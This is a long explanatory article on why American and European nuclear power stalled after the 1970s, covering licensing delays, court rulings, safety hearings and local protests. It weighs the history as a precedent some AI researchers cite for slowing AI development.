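# The Stalled Expansion of Nuclear Power as a Precedent for Slowing a Valuable Technology

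## What happened to nuclear power, and why is it cited as a precedent?

Nuclear power is electricity generated from the heat of splitting atoms. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached full power in December 1957. By 1978 American utilities and federal agencies had ordered 259 reactors, and officials in Washington had forecast that nuclear plants would supply more than half of the country's electricity by the twenty-first century. The orders then stopped, and utilities cancelled nearly half of the reactors they had ordered. Several European countries also gave up building, and some later closed reactors that still worked. The stall affected new orders and construction starts, while existing reactors kept running and utilities finished many of those already under construction.

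Some researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence see this history as a precedent. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, treats nuclear power as a technology that some countries turned down even though they lost a great deal by doing so. The argument is that if democracies could do this once, they might also be able to slow AI. The strength of the precedent depends on what caused the stall, which is still disputed.

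### How a reactor makes electricity, and who pays for it

A reactor core holds rods of uranium fuel. A neutron can split certain uranium nuclei into lighter ones, releasing heat and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in turn. Control rods absorb neutrons to hold this chain reaction at a steady rate. The heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine and generator, much as in a coal plant. The lighter nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, so operators have to keep cooling the core even when they have shut the plant down. Much of the argument over reactor safety is about the possibility that cooling fails for long enough to melt the fuel, which may let radioactive material escape.

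Uranium fuel has about 10,000 times the energy density of fossil fuels, as AI Impacts notes, so a nuclear plant needs very little of it. Most of the money goes into construction. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994), an article for the US government's energy statistics agency, puts capital costs at 60 to 70% of the cost of each kilowatt-hour. A gas plant is cheap to build, but most of its cost is the fuel it burns throughout its life. Comparisons between the two therefore depend on which measure of cost is used. Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if it could be built in a single night, and so excludes interest. Levelised cost averages construction, fuel and operating costs over all the electricity the plant produces in its life.

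The construction schedule matters so much because of interest. If a utility borrows $1 billion at 10% a year and pays nothing back until the plant runs, the utility will owe about $1.6 billion after five years and $2.6 billion after ten. A half-finished reactor also earns nothing, while the owner of a gas plant can at least burn less fuel if demand is lower than expected.

American utilities could take on such debts because of how their prices were set. A typical private utility had a monopoly in its area, and a state public utility commission decided what it could charge. The usual formula allowed the company to collect its operating costs, plus depreciation (the yearly share of the plant's original cost), plus a percentage return on the capital not yet recovered. At an allowed return of 10%, the return on a $1 billion plant would be about $100 million in the first year. So long as the commission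 accepted the spending, a more expensive plant brought the company a larger return, and customers carried most of the risk. Gielecki and Hewlett describe this as a regulatory bargain under which utilities were "virtually assured" of recovering construction costs. They count the bargain's later collapse among the reasons utilities became wary of projects that take a decade to build.

### The boom and the forecasts

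The federal government wanted nuclear power to succeed. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954. The AEC both promoted the technology and licensed the plants until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation.

A commercial market for nuclear plants appeared suddenly. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, a Department of Energy history, trace it to December 1963, when the Jersey Central Power and Light Company announced that it would buy a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. General Electric offered the whole plant at a firm price, adjustable only for inflation, and the utility expected it to cost less than a conventional plant, even without a subsidy. Utilities soon bought eight more of these "turnkey" plants. The manufacturers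 faced large unforeseen costs, but the sales made nuclear power look like an ordinary commercial product. By 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the largest plant then operating produced 255 megawatts, according to the same history.

Official forecasts were well above actual orders. In 1972 the AEC expected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. The low figure in its 1974 forecast was still 850 gigawatts, according to a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a successor agency cut that to 625 a year later. Project Independence, the federal plan for energy self-sufficiency that followed the 1973 Arab oil embargo, projected that nuclear plants would provide 30 to 40% of generating capability within ten to fifteen years and more than 50% by the twenty-first century. Nuclear's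 actual share was about 5% when *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974), a NASA report, cited a similar estimate that nuclear output would equal or exceed that of fossil fuels by 2000.

In 2000, the United States had 98 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, less than an eighth of the Atomic Energy Commission's lowest 1972 forecast for that year. Nuclear plants supplied 19.8% of the country's electricity, about the same share as in 1988.

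Part of that gap comes from forecasters' errors about energy in general rather than from restraint. Models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated total American energy demand in 2000, as a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences shows, because they extrapolated from years of cheap oil. The shortfall in nuclear power's share, 20% against a forecast of more than 50%, is a fairer measure than the shortfall in gigawatts because it removes most of the error about total demand. Some error remains because a country changes its mix of power plants mostly by adding new ones, and it adds few of any kind when demand grows slowly.

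### The size of the stall

The record of reactor orders is less open to dispute than the forecasts. The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, which tracks every commercial American reactor from order to shutdown.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at year end | Nuclear share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
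| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 15 | 0.6% |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 | 1.4% |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 | 3.1% |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 4.5% |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 | 6.1% |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 | 9.0% |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 | 9.4% |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 | 11.8% |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 | 12.5% |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 | 11.3% |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 | 12.6% |
| 1988 | 0 | 3 | 109 | 19.5% |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 | 19.0% |

Utilities placed 108 of the 259 orders in three years, from 1972 to 1974. Orders then fell abruptly, and Holl and colleagues write of a "de facto" national moratorium on buying nuclear equipment by the time Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. Utilities finished none of the 41 reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978.

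Of the 259 units, 132 received a licence to run at full power. Utilities cancelled 124, of which 53 went before 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Construction on the remaining three had stopped indefinitely when the agency compiled its table. A reactor needed two federal approvals, a construction permit before building and an operating licence before running. Regulators issued 177 construction permits, so utilities abandoned about 42 reactors after receiving one. In February 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, wrote in the foreword to a report that the "present nuclear era is drawing to a close." The report's cover showed a plant in Washington State that its owners had deferred, perhaps for good, when it was 60% complete and they had spent $2.1 billion.

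The gap in construction starts lasted about 35 years. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, puts the last start before the gap in 1977, while AI Impacts dates the gap from 1978. Both say it ended in 2013, when construction began on two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Work on older projects continued during the gap. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, which received its construction permit in 1973, was still under construction at the end of 2011, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*.

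Output kept rising through the stall because utilities were still completing plants they had already ordered. American reactors produced 84 billion kilowatt-hours in 1973, 255 billion in 1979 and 577 billion in 1990. GAO's *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power* (1979), a report from Congress's audit office, found that nuclear plants had supplied over half of the growth in American electricity output since 1972. In 1978, nuclear output grew by about a tenth, but utilities ordered just two reactors. Output dipped in 1979 and 1980, then rose every year until 1990. After 1990 the number of reactors fell from 112 to 104, yet by 2010 output had risen another 40%, to 807 billion kilowatt-hours, mainly because the plants spent far less time out of service. Nuclear power's share of American electricity stayed close to 20% throughout those two decades.

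The course of nuclear power varied across Europe. In 1980 France had 15 reactors in operation and 31 under construction, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. By the middle of the decade nuclear plants supplied about half the electricity in France and Belgium, over 40% in Sweden and Finland, and over 20% in West Germany and Switzerland, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* (1985). All of these shares were higher than the American one. But West Germany started no new reactor after 1982, and a united Germany later decided to close its existing ones, with the last due to shut in April 2023. Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Austria, Denmark and Ireland made nuclear power illegal. The term "the stall" therefore covers at least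 two different situations, since in some countries, such as the United States, buyers disappeared, while in others governments or voters rejected the technology.

### The claim that this was restraint

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022), an essay published by AI Impacts in December of that year, brought the claim to a wide audience among people worried about AI. Grace was answering the common objection that technology follows a fixed path, so trying to slow any part of it would be both futile and extreme. Grace replies that people leave valuable technologies unused all the time, and lists about ten whose progress or uptake seems drastically slower than it could be because of concern about safety or ethics. Nuclear energy is on the list, but Grace gives no argument for including it and offers the whole list as a guess. Grace still draws the broad conclusion that people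 make real choices about technology in the face of economic forces "feebler than commonly thought".

Heninger's case study followed in March 2023. It sorts countries into those that embraced nuclear power, such as France; those that kept their reactors but regulated new ones so heavily that they became impractical to build, such as the United States; those that decided to close their reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, such as Germany; and those that had rejected the technology for decades, such as Italy. It estimates that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year by resisting nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the index to the series, lists only two other cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Nuclear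 power is the only one of the three that had already grown into a large industry with buyers, sellers and government backing, which is probably why people who argue from precedent rely on it so heavily.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. A case has to pass three tests, so a promising technology that stopped growing does not qualify on that basis alone.

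For nuclear power to be a precedent, it must have been valuable compared with the alternatives. Customers get the same electricity from a reactor as from a coal plant, so the benefit of nuclear power is the money it saves plus the harm it avoids from smoke and carbon dioxide. If reactors built to a reasonable standard of safety would have cost more than coal plants, the only incentive to build them was to avoid that harm.

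Some actor must also have been able to capture that value. Cleaner air benefits everyone downwind, but the utility that builds the reactor cannot charge them for it. Under state-set prices, most of the savings on fuel also went to customers. The company that had to order the reactor could therefore have little incentive to do so, even if the benefit to society was large. A national government can take these wider benefits into account because it answers to the people who receive them, and AI Impacts names "some countries" as the key actors in the nuclear case.

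Last, concern about harm to others must have stopped it. The choice of actor matters here too, but this time the utility fits better than the country. The condition fits a utility fairly well because in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a catastrophic accident, so much of the damage from a meltdown would have fallen on other people. It fits a country badly because German or Italian voters who feared a meltdown at home feared for themselves and their families, which looks more like ordinary caution than like giving something up for outsiders. The case is hard to fit to a strict reading of the definition, since the country captures the value while the utility escapes the harm.

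It is also unclear whether concern about harm caused the slowdown. The World Nuclear Association attributes the American gap largely to cheaper gas generation and to the construction delays of the 1970s and 1980s. A 1989 GAO report named inflation, high interest rates and falling demand forecasts alongside serious questions about safety. These explanations are hard to separate because fear can raise costs. If public alarm led to stricter rules that made reactors unaffordable, a utility that declined to order one because of the cost was still responding indirectly to that alarm. But if costs would have risen anyway, the utility was simply avoiding a bad investment.

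Heninger thinks safety regulation drove up American costs but acknowledges not knowing why the rules tightened. The NRC's incentives may not have been aligned with getting plants built, or activists may have pursued delay as a deliberate strategy. The activist explanation would make the slowdown something like deliberate restraint, while the incentive explanation would make it closer to an accident of institutional design, in which a large benefit was lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

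## How did federal licensing and lawsuits slow American reactors?

Heninger suggests that activists pursued delay as a strategy and that regulators had little incentive to get plants built. Licensing records can be used to check both suggestions. Outsiders had a legal right to contest each application. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for utilities that applied in 1967 to 38 months for those that applied in 1970. Yet regulators never formally rejected a permit application, and opponents lost most of the arguments they raised.

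### The route to a licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separated the construction permit from the operating licence so that a utility could start building before its engineers had finished the design. Walker (2000) writes in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* that Atomic Energy Commission officials knew that letting construction begin with safety questions still open was debatable, but saw no alternative because the technology was young and the government wanted it developed quickly. To get a construction permit, a utility had only to give "reasonable assurance" that its plant could run without undue risk to the public.

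An earlier history, Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), sets out the steps as they stood in 1964:

1. The utility discussed possible sites with the AEC's staff and then filed an application, which included a preliminary report on the plant's hazards.
2. Staff engineers examined the site, the design calculations, the safety systems and the company's finances. They usually found something missing and asked for revisions.
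3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of fifteen outside experts, carried out its own review. Congress had made this compulsory in 1957.
4. A licensing board, made up of a hearing examiner and two technical experts, held a public hearing. This was also compulsory.
5. If the board approved the plant and the AEC's commissioners did not overrule it, the AEC issued the construction permit. Opponents could appeal to the federal courts.
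6. During construction the utility submitted its completed design and operating plans, and both the staff and the advisory committee reviewed the plant again.
7. The AEC issued the operating licence. It held a second hearing only if intervenors asked for one or if it thought the public interest called for one.

By the late 1970s regulators were also reviewing each plant's effects on the environment and on competition between power companies. The compulsory hearing still has critics. In July 2026 the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) listed abolishing the hearing among proposed reforms.

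An intervenor could join either hearing by filing a petition with a list of objections, and the board then decided which objections to hear. In *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), a study of licensing cases from 1966 to 1978, Linda Cohen describes a group that filed 223 objections to Duke Power's McGuire plant, of which the board admitted about a dozen. The board could hear only objections to the particular plant, so an intervenor could argue that a reactor would break the AEC's radiation limit but not that the limit was too high. Opponents who wanted to change the limit had to take part in a separate rulemaking that covered all reactors.

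Cohen cites an estimate that a full intervention cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, including lawyers and expert witnesses. A group that opposed Duke Power's Catawba plant without a lawyer agreed to submit its evidence in writing, then found that the rules barred the board from accepting the technical articles the group had collected on radiation. Of the 92 permit cases in Cohen's sample that regulators decided before 1977, 18% had no opponent and 33% had a well-funded one.

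Intervenors also entered the process late, because no utility went to a hearing while the AEC's staff still opposed its plant. Opponents therefore faced the company and the regulators on the same side. The absence of formal refusals also makes the AEC look more lenient than it was. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) notes that utilities gave up planned reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after the staff indicated that approval was unlikely. According to Cohen, regulators required design changes in every construction permit application they reviewed up to 1978.

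A utility could not start work on the reactor itself until it had the permit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1979 that each month of delay at this stage cost $3.6 million, or about a third of 1% of the plant's construction cost. That figure covers only interest and replacement power, and Cohen's fuller estimate was above two-thirds of 1%. By these estimates, an extra year of waiting would add roughly 4 to 8% to the cost of a plant, enough to decide a close choice between a reactor and a coal plant. However, Rand judged in a 1978 study that permit time probably did not significantly influence cost. The delay estimates also leave out the effect of new rules on construction costs, which is a separate dispute.

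Delay at the end of the process was worse than earlier delay because the utility had already spent the money. If a company had borrowed $1 billion at 10% to build a reactor, it would owe about $8 million in interest for every month the finished plant waited for a licence. Long lead times also made it harder to decide whether to build. By the late 1970s a utility had to estimate demand for electricity ten to twelve years ahead, and utilities' forecasts had often been wrong since the 1973 oil embargo.

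### The backlog and the Calvert Cliffs judgment

Licensing began to slow before the courts became involved. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, according to Walker. The applications were also harder to judge because nobody had much experience of how such large reactors would behave. The AEC had issued construction permits for 38 units larger than Oyster Creek before that plant began operating in 1969.

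On 1 January 1970 President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) interpreted the law narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, to consider environmental issues at a hearing only if someone raised them, and to exclude them from any case in which it had announced a hearing before March 1971. AEC officials feared power shortages, had too few staff to handle their existing reactor applications, and believed that nuclear plants did less environmental damage than coal plants.

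Opponents of two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, took the AEC to court. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency on all its main arguments. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that its "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to assess each plant itself, whether or not anyone objected, and weigh the environmental harm against the benefits. It also had to consider harms other than radiation, such as the effect of warm waste water on fish.

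The ruling affected 83 reactors, including some that were nearly finished. An executive at Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, complained that delaying its nearly complete Indian Point 2 reactor would force it to rely on older plants that did much more environmental damage. But the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, wanted to repair the agency's reputation, and the commissioners decided not to appeal. In October 1971 he told an industry meeting that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political battles.

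Accounts of the halt that followed tend to exaggerate it. Benson repeats an earlier description of licensing as at a "standstill for 18 months", which would mean until early 1973. But Cohen's sample includes nine construction permits and six operating licences that the AEC issued in 1972. In June of that year, Congress also allowed the AEC to grant temporary operating licences without a full environmental review. The disruption was still severe, and Walker blames the AEC for much of it, arguing that the agency would probably have caused less delay if it had complied with the law from the beginning, as the Army Corps of Engineers did more willingly.

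Benson measured the change from the dates on which utilities applied for and received construction permits. Reviews that ended before the judgment took an average of 14 months. Those under way at the time took 40 months, and those that began afterwards took 33. Benson suggests that the later applicants waited less time than those already under review because they knew what the AEC would require.

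The jump from 14 to 40 months overstates the effect of the judgment. Slow reviews were more likely than quick ones to still be in progress on any given date, so part of the gap comes from how the cases are divided. Reviews were also already getting longer. In Cohen's figures, the average wait rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1967 to 23 months for those filed in 1968. Cohen attributes that increase to Calvert Cliffs, but a utility that applied in mid-1968 and waited 23 months would have had its permit a year before the court ruled. The backlog and the difficulty of judging larger reactors are better explanations for the early slowdown.

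The Calvert Cliffs judgment made reactors slower to license, and the delays made them more expensive, but the judgment cannot by itself explain why orders collapsed after 1974. Utilities already knew about the ruling when orders peaked in 1972 and 1973, so the longer reviews did not deter buyers at first.

### The hearings on emergency cooling

After the judgment the AEC required utilities to analyse the environmental effects of possible accidents, but it excluded the most severe ones as too improbable. Reactor engineers had worried about some of these since the mid-1960s. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency supply failed, the melting core might break through the containment building. Until then regulators had counted on that building to hold in the radiation from any accident. Now they had to prevent a meltdown, so the emergency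 cooling system had to work.

Experiments at the Atomic Energy Commission's test site in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971 cast doubt on whether emergency cooling would work. Researchers heated a small model core electrically, let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the water from reaching the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the period, the model was a poor imitation of a power reactor, with a core nine inches long instead of twelve feet. The tests showed that engineers could not reliably predict what would happen in real plants, though they did not show that the plants' emergency systems would fail.

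The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly, keeping the test results from the public and even from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised it for Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower temperatures and produce less power. News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, formed in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, attacked the interim rules as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts.

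The AEC then held a public hearing covering all reactors, hoping to avoid repeating the same argument in every licensing case. It began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Three states, the four main reactor manufacturers, several utilities and an alliance of sixty citizen groups took part, and the transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages. The testimony exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts and further damaged the agency's reputation.

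The final rules, issued at the end of 1973, made small but important changes to the interim ones. The AEC also applied them to reactors that already had licences. Such retrofits were rare. Cohen counts only two major ones by 1978, this one and the fire protections that followed a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire protections cost about $1 million per plant. Changing the emergency cooling was far more expensive, and Consolidated Edison closed its oldest reactor, Indian Point 1, rather than install a new system. Most owners instead faced the risk that regulators would change their requirements while a plant was still being designed or built.

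These hearings are better evidence than Calvert Cliffs of restraint motivated by safety. Opponents pressed the issue, but a failed experiment and some of the government's own scientists supported their case. Even so, the AEC was trying to make reactors safe enough to build, and nobody in charge of licensing had decided that the country should do without them.

### A new regulator and a Supreme Court ruling

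The cooling dispute strengthened the case for breaking up the AEC. Critics had long argued that an agency could not both promote nuclear power and judge its safety. After the oil embargo, President Nixon also wanted a separate agency, but his reason was that one concentrating on licensing might approve plants faster. In 1974 Congress passed a law creating the NRC, which opened in January 1975 with no duty to promote the industry.

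The incentive problem that Heninger describes seems to have begun with the NRC, which people would blame for an accident but not credit for a new plant. That was too late to explain why licensing first slowed down. Average permit times peaked for applications filed in 1970, when the regulator was still an agency that wanted reactors built. Orders had also begun to fall before the NRC opened, although they did not collapse until 1975, its first year. The NRC's incentives might help explain why it was hard to finish plants after 1975 or to revive the market later.

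The courts interrupted licensing again in 1976. The appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC had not dealt properly with the environmental effects of reprocessing used fuel and disposing of waste. One of the cases concerned the Vermont Yankee plant. In August the NRC stopped issuing permits and licences, then resumed three months later under revised guidelines.

The halt delayed even uncontested plants. In 1974 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, applied to build reactors at Hartsville, Tennessee. No private group contested the application, but the permit took 32 months. Congress's auditors, whose findings Cohen quotes, thought that about seven of those months were unnecessary. The court rulings accounted for about three months. The regulators also took 57 days to decide that the application was complete, though their own standard was 30, and another 33 days to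 publish a short notice. These delays overlapped with others, including a hearing that started months late.

In April 1978 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. It held that judges could not generally make an agency follow procedures beyond those required by law or the agency's own rules. The justices added that Congress had chosen to try nuclear energy and that courts should not undo that choice by inventing procedures. Agencies still had to meet their duties under environmental law, including those that followed from *Calvert Cliffs*. The decision protected the NRC from one kind of lawsuit, but it came too late to help reactor sales, which had almost stopped.

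### Did opponents cause the delay?

Many in the industry believed that opponents used hearings to delay plants they could not stop. Cohen tested this with a sample of 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. The study sorted objections by subject and recorded how each one ended. It then estimated how much longer a review took when intervenors raised a given subject, controlling for the year of the application and the other subjects raised.

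| Subject of objection | Rejected or set aside | Difference in review time, months | Standard error, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 21 of 25 | +6.4 | 3.4 |
| Environmental harm, such as warm waste water | 14 of 22 | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| Safety in normal operation | 20 of 24 | +0.5 | 3.3 |
| Accidents | 18 of 18 | +11.2 | 3.5 |
| Construction quality, evacuation and security | 14 of 14 | +7.1 | 3.2 |
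| Procedure | 21 of 40 | −3.7 | 2.9 |

The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. By that standard, only accidents and the group that includes evacuation plans were clearly associated with longer reviews.

Apart from complaints about procedure, intervenors raised 103 objections. Benson counts 89 that boards rejected or set aside, although the subtotals in Cohen's table add up to 87. Only four objections ended in a major victory for the intervenors, and even a major victory might not stop a plant. At Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, environmentalists established that the AEC had to consider whether saving energy could make the reactor unnecessary. The board did so and still approved the reactor. Shortly afterwards, the utility postponed construction by a year because demand for electricity was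 lower than it had forecast.

Objections about accidents were associated with the longest delays, even though boards rejected them in all 18 cases on the grounds that they concerned reactors in general and so did not belong in the hearing. Boards often ruled only after hearing the intervenors' evidence, which took time. Cohen also thinks the NRC's staff prepared more carefully when they expected a challenge, which could have lengthened reviews and perhaps improved them.

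Cohen found no sign that complaints about procedure lengthened cases, as they should have if opponents had been winning time through legal manoeuvres. Nearly all the cases with well-funded opponents included such complaints. Boards could also have dismissed general arguments about accidents at the start, and Cohen infers that they let the discussion continue because they and the staff were unsure about reactor safety. At Catawba, for example, the board rejected the intervenors' case on emergency cooling, though it and the staff remained concerned about the system. Cohen concludes that delays came mainly from the regulators' uncertainty, and warns that reforms to speed up licensing could make reactors less safe.

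That inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Intervenors may have raised the risk of accidents mostly against plants that were already hard to approve, such as those near towns, and 18 cases is a small number. Comparing applications from the same year also hides delays that affected every case, including delays that followed lawsuits. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), concludes that public participation had a major impact on licensing. Both findings can be true if opponents affected licensing mainly by winning in court and asking questions that regulators could not answer, rather than by prolonging hearings.

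Bureaucracy caused some delays that had nothing to do with safety or opponents. Nobody contested the Forked River plant in New Jersey, but assembling a licensing board for it took 26 months. According to a 1978 article on licensing reform in the Cato Institute's archive, disagreements between federal agencies stopped work at Seabrook in New Hampshire for more than half a year after the plant was approved. The NRC itself complained that red tape was strangling the system. Cohen dismisses such delays too quickly, although they do not account for the pattern in the table.

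### Did longer reviews make reactors safer?

When Cohen wrote, few data existed on whether slower licensing led to safer plants. Benson later studied 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020, using the reports operators must file after events such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety equipment failure. A reactor whose operating-licence review had lasted 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reported incidents per month. Benson adjusted for the reactors' size and age, their builders' experience and state politics.

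Operating-licence reviews averaged 21 months if they ended before Calvert Cliffs and 82 months if they began after it. By Benson's estimate, an increase of that size goes with 42% fewer incidents. Most of the review took place during construction, so the increase does not mean that finished plants stood idle for five extra years. When construction fell behind, the review usually lasted longer too.

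Benson warns that the result does not prove scrutiny caused the improvement. Some utilities slowed their own reviews because they were short of money or expected less demand, and the reactors may have differed in ways the data do not capture. The estimate stayed at about 0.4% when Benson controlled for each plant's construction cost and schedule, which makes some of these explanations less likely. But the incidents are rarely serious, so fewer of them may not mean a lower risk of a meltdown.

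Other parts of the process showed no such benefit. Reactors that had waited longer for a construction permit did not have fewer incidents. Neither did reactors whose state governments had filed more documents in the licensing case, even though heavy state involvement was associated with longer reviews. Experience running the plants seems to have mattered far more than licensing. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer incident reports in 2020 than in 1984.

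Benson's method may still miss the most valuable results of the scrutiny. Rules such as those on emergency cooling applied to all reactors, so comparing reactors with one another cannot measure the rules' effect. The rules also could not cover every way a plant might fail. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling system started as designed, but operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water and reduced the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

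## How did local protest and state governments block American reactors?

Opponents usually lost in federal hearings, but a reactor also needed a site, state approval and paying customers. Each of these requirements gave opponents another way to fight a project. They stopped a few plants, including one that was already finished. State officials also made it less certain that a utility would recover its money, which probably mattered more than those defeats to companies deciding whether to order a reactor.

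### Ravenswood and Bodega Bay

In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a 1,000-megawatt reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. No nuclear plant then running in the United States produced as much as 300 megawatts. Walker explains that the company wanted to avoid the cost of transmission lines, which it estimated at $3 million a mile in the city because many had to go underground. It also hoped to reduce air pollution and its exposure to coal strikes.

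About five million people lived or worked within five miles of the site. For a reactor of that power, the AEC's sample calculation gave a minimum distance of 21.5 miles from the nearest built-up area of 25,000 people. Most residents who wrote to the AEC argued that a reactor did not belong in a city, though few objected to nuclear power elsewhere. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told Congress that he "would not dream" of living in Queens if the company built the plant. A city councilman proposed banning industrial reactors from New York, but the AEC's chairman at the time questioned whether a city had the legal power to do so.

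Consolidated Edison withdrew in January 1964, saying it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. One of the AEC's outside advisers noticed that this contradicted the company's earlier argument about transmission costs. By then the AEC's staff had calculated that a serious accident could expose people to more radiation than the siting guidelines allowed, even if every safety system worked. Walker thinks the doubts of the staff and advisers were a major reason for the withdrawal, and may have been the deciding one. The protests drew attention to the site, but the staff would probably have reached the same conclusion without them.

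Public opposition mattered more at Bodega Bay, a fishing village about fifty miles northwest of San Francisco. Pacific Gas and Electric planned a 325-megawatt reactor on the headland. Residents objected that it would spoil the scenery and harm fishing and marine research. California's utilities commission dismissed these objections, and the AEC had no authority to consider scenery. The main opposition group, which had about 800 members, therefore focused on earthquakes. The San Andreas fault zone ran through the bay, and its edge was about a thousand feet from the site.

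The group's leader, David Pesonen, later admitted that at first "our concern was scenery," but the earthquake argument proved serious. A seismologist who inspected the excavation for the group reported a major fault. Days after the group published his findings, a government geologist and the company's own consultant also found a fault there. Experts disagreed about whether it was likely to move. The company proposed setting the reactor on a bed of sand with three feet of clearance around it, so the ground could shift without breaking the plant. The AEC's outside advisers accepted the design, but its staff refused to rely on a design nobody could test.

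Pacific Gas and Electric withdrew in October 1964, just after California's governor urged it to build somewhere else. The company had already spent $4 million and dug a hole 73 feet deep. Walker concludes that the protests had an important influence because the experts were divided, although nobody can measure how large that influence was.

The early campaigns blocked some sites, but both companies built reactors elsewhere. Consolidated Edison built more reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City, and Pacific Gas and Electric built two at Diablo Canyon, farther down the California coast. Lanouette (1985) reports that Diablo Canyon took 17 years and $5.6 billion to complete.

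### From local campaigns to the Seabrook occupations

A victory at one site could help opponents elsewhere. In *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism*, a study of American anti-nuclear protests, Piazza and Perretti (2020) found that protest increased after a company cancelled a reactor. Activists stayed organised after the local threat had gone, and the victory at Bodega Bay helped build a wider movement.

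National organisations helped local groups share lawyers, experts and tactics. David Brower left the Sierra Club, a large conservation organisation, partly because of a dispute over Diablo Canyon. In 1969 he founded Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear power. In 1974 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader brought local opponents together in Washington for a conference called Critical Mass.

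The best-known protests took place at Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire. After the NRC approved construction of two reactors there in 1976, opponents formed the Clamshell Alliance and began occupying the site. Police arrested 18 people at the first occupation that August and about 180 at the second. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people walked onto the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. Many refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks.

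The alliance trained participants in nonviolence and organized them into small groups that made decisions by consensus. Opponents of other plants, including Diablo Canyon, copied this method. In June 1978 the alliance held a legal rally instead of another occupation. The rally drew about 20,000 people but divided the alliance's members over tactics.

The occupations brought national attention to Seabrook but did not stop construction. A dispute over electricity bills did more damage to the utility. Public Service Company of New Hampshire wanted to charge customers for the reactors while it was still building them. In 1978 voters replaced the governor who supported this charge, and the legislature banned it the next year. The company then had to borrow more and went bankrupt in January 1988. The owners abandoned the second reactor, but the first began commercial operation in 1990.

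### What states could do

The Atomic Energy Act left radiation safety to the federal government. States kept their traditional authority to regulate electricity prices and land use and to decide whether new power plants were needed. A state that wanted to block a reactor therefore had to show that it was acting for a reason other than radiation safety.

California blocked new reactors with a 1976 law based on the uncertain cost of nuclear waste. Used fuel remains radioactive for thousands of years, and the United States had no permanent place to put it. Utilities stored it in pools beside their reactors, and a plant whose pool filled up might have to close. The law barred new plants until a state energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated method of permanent disposal. The state legislature could overrule that finding.

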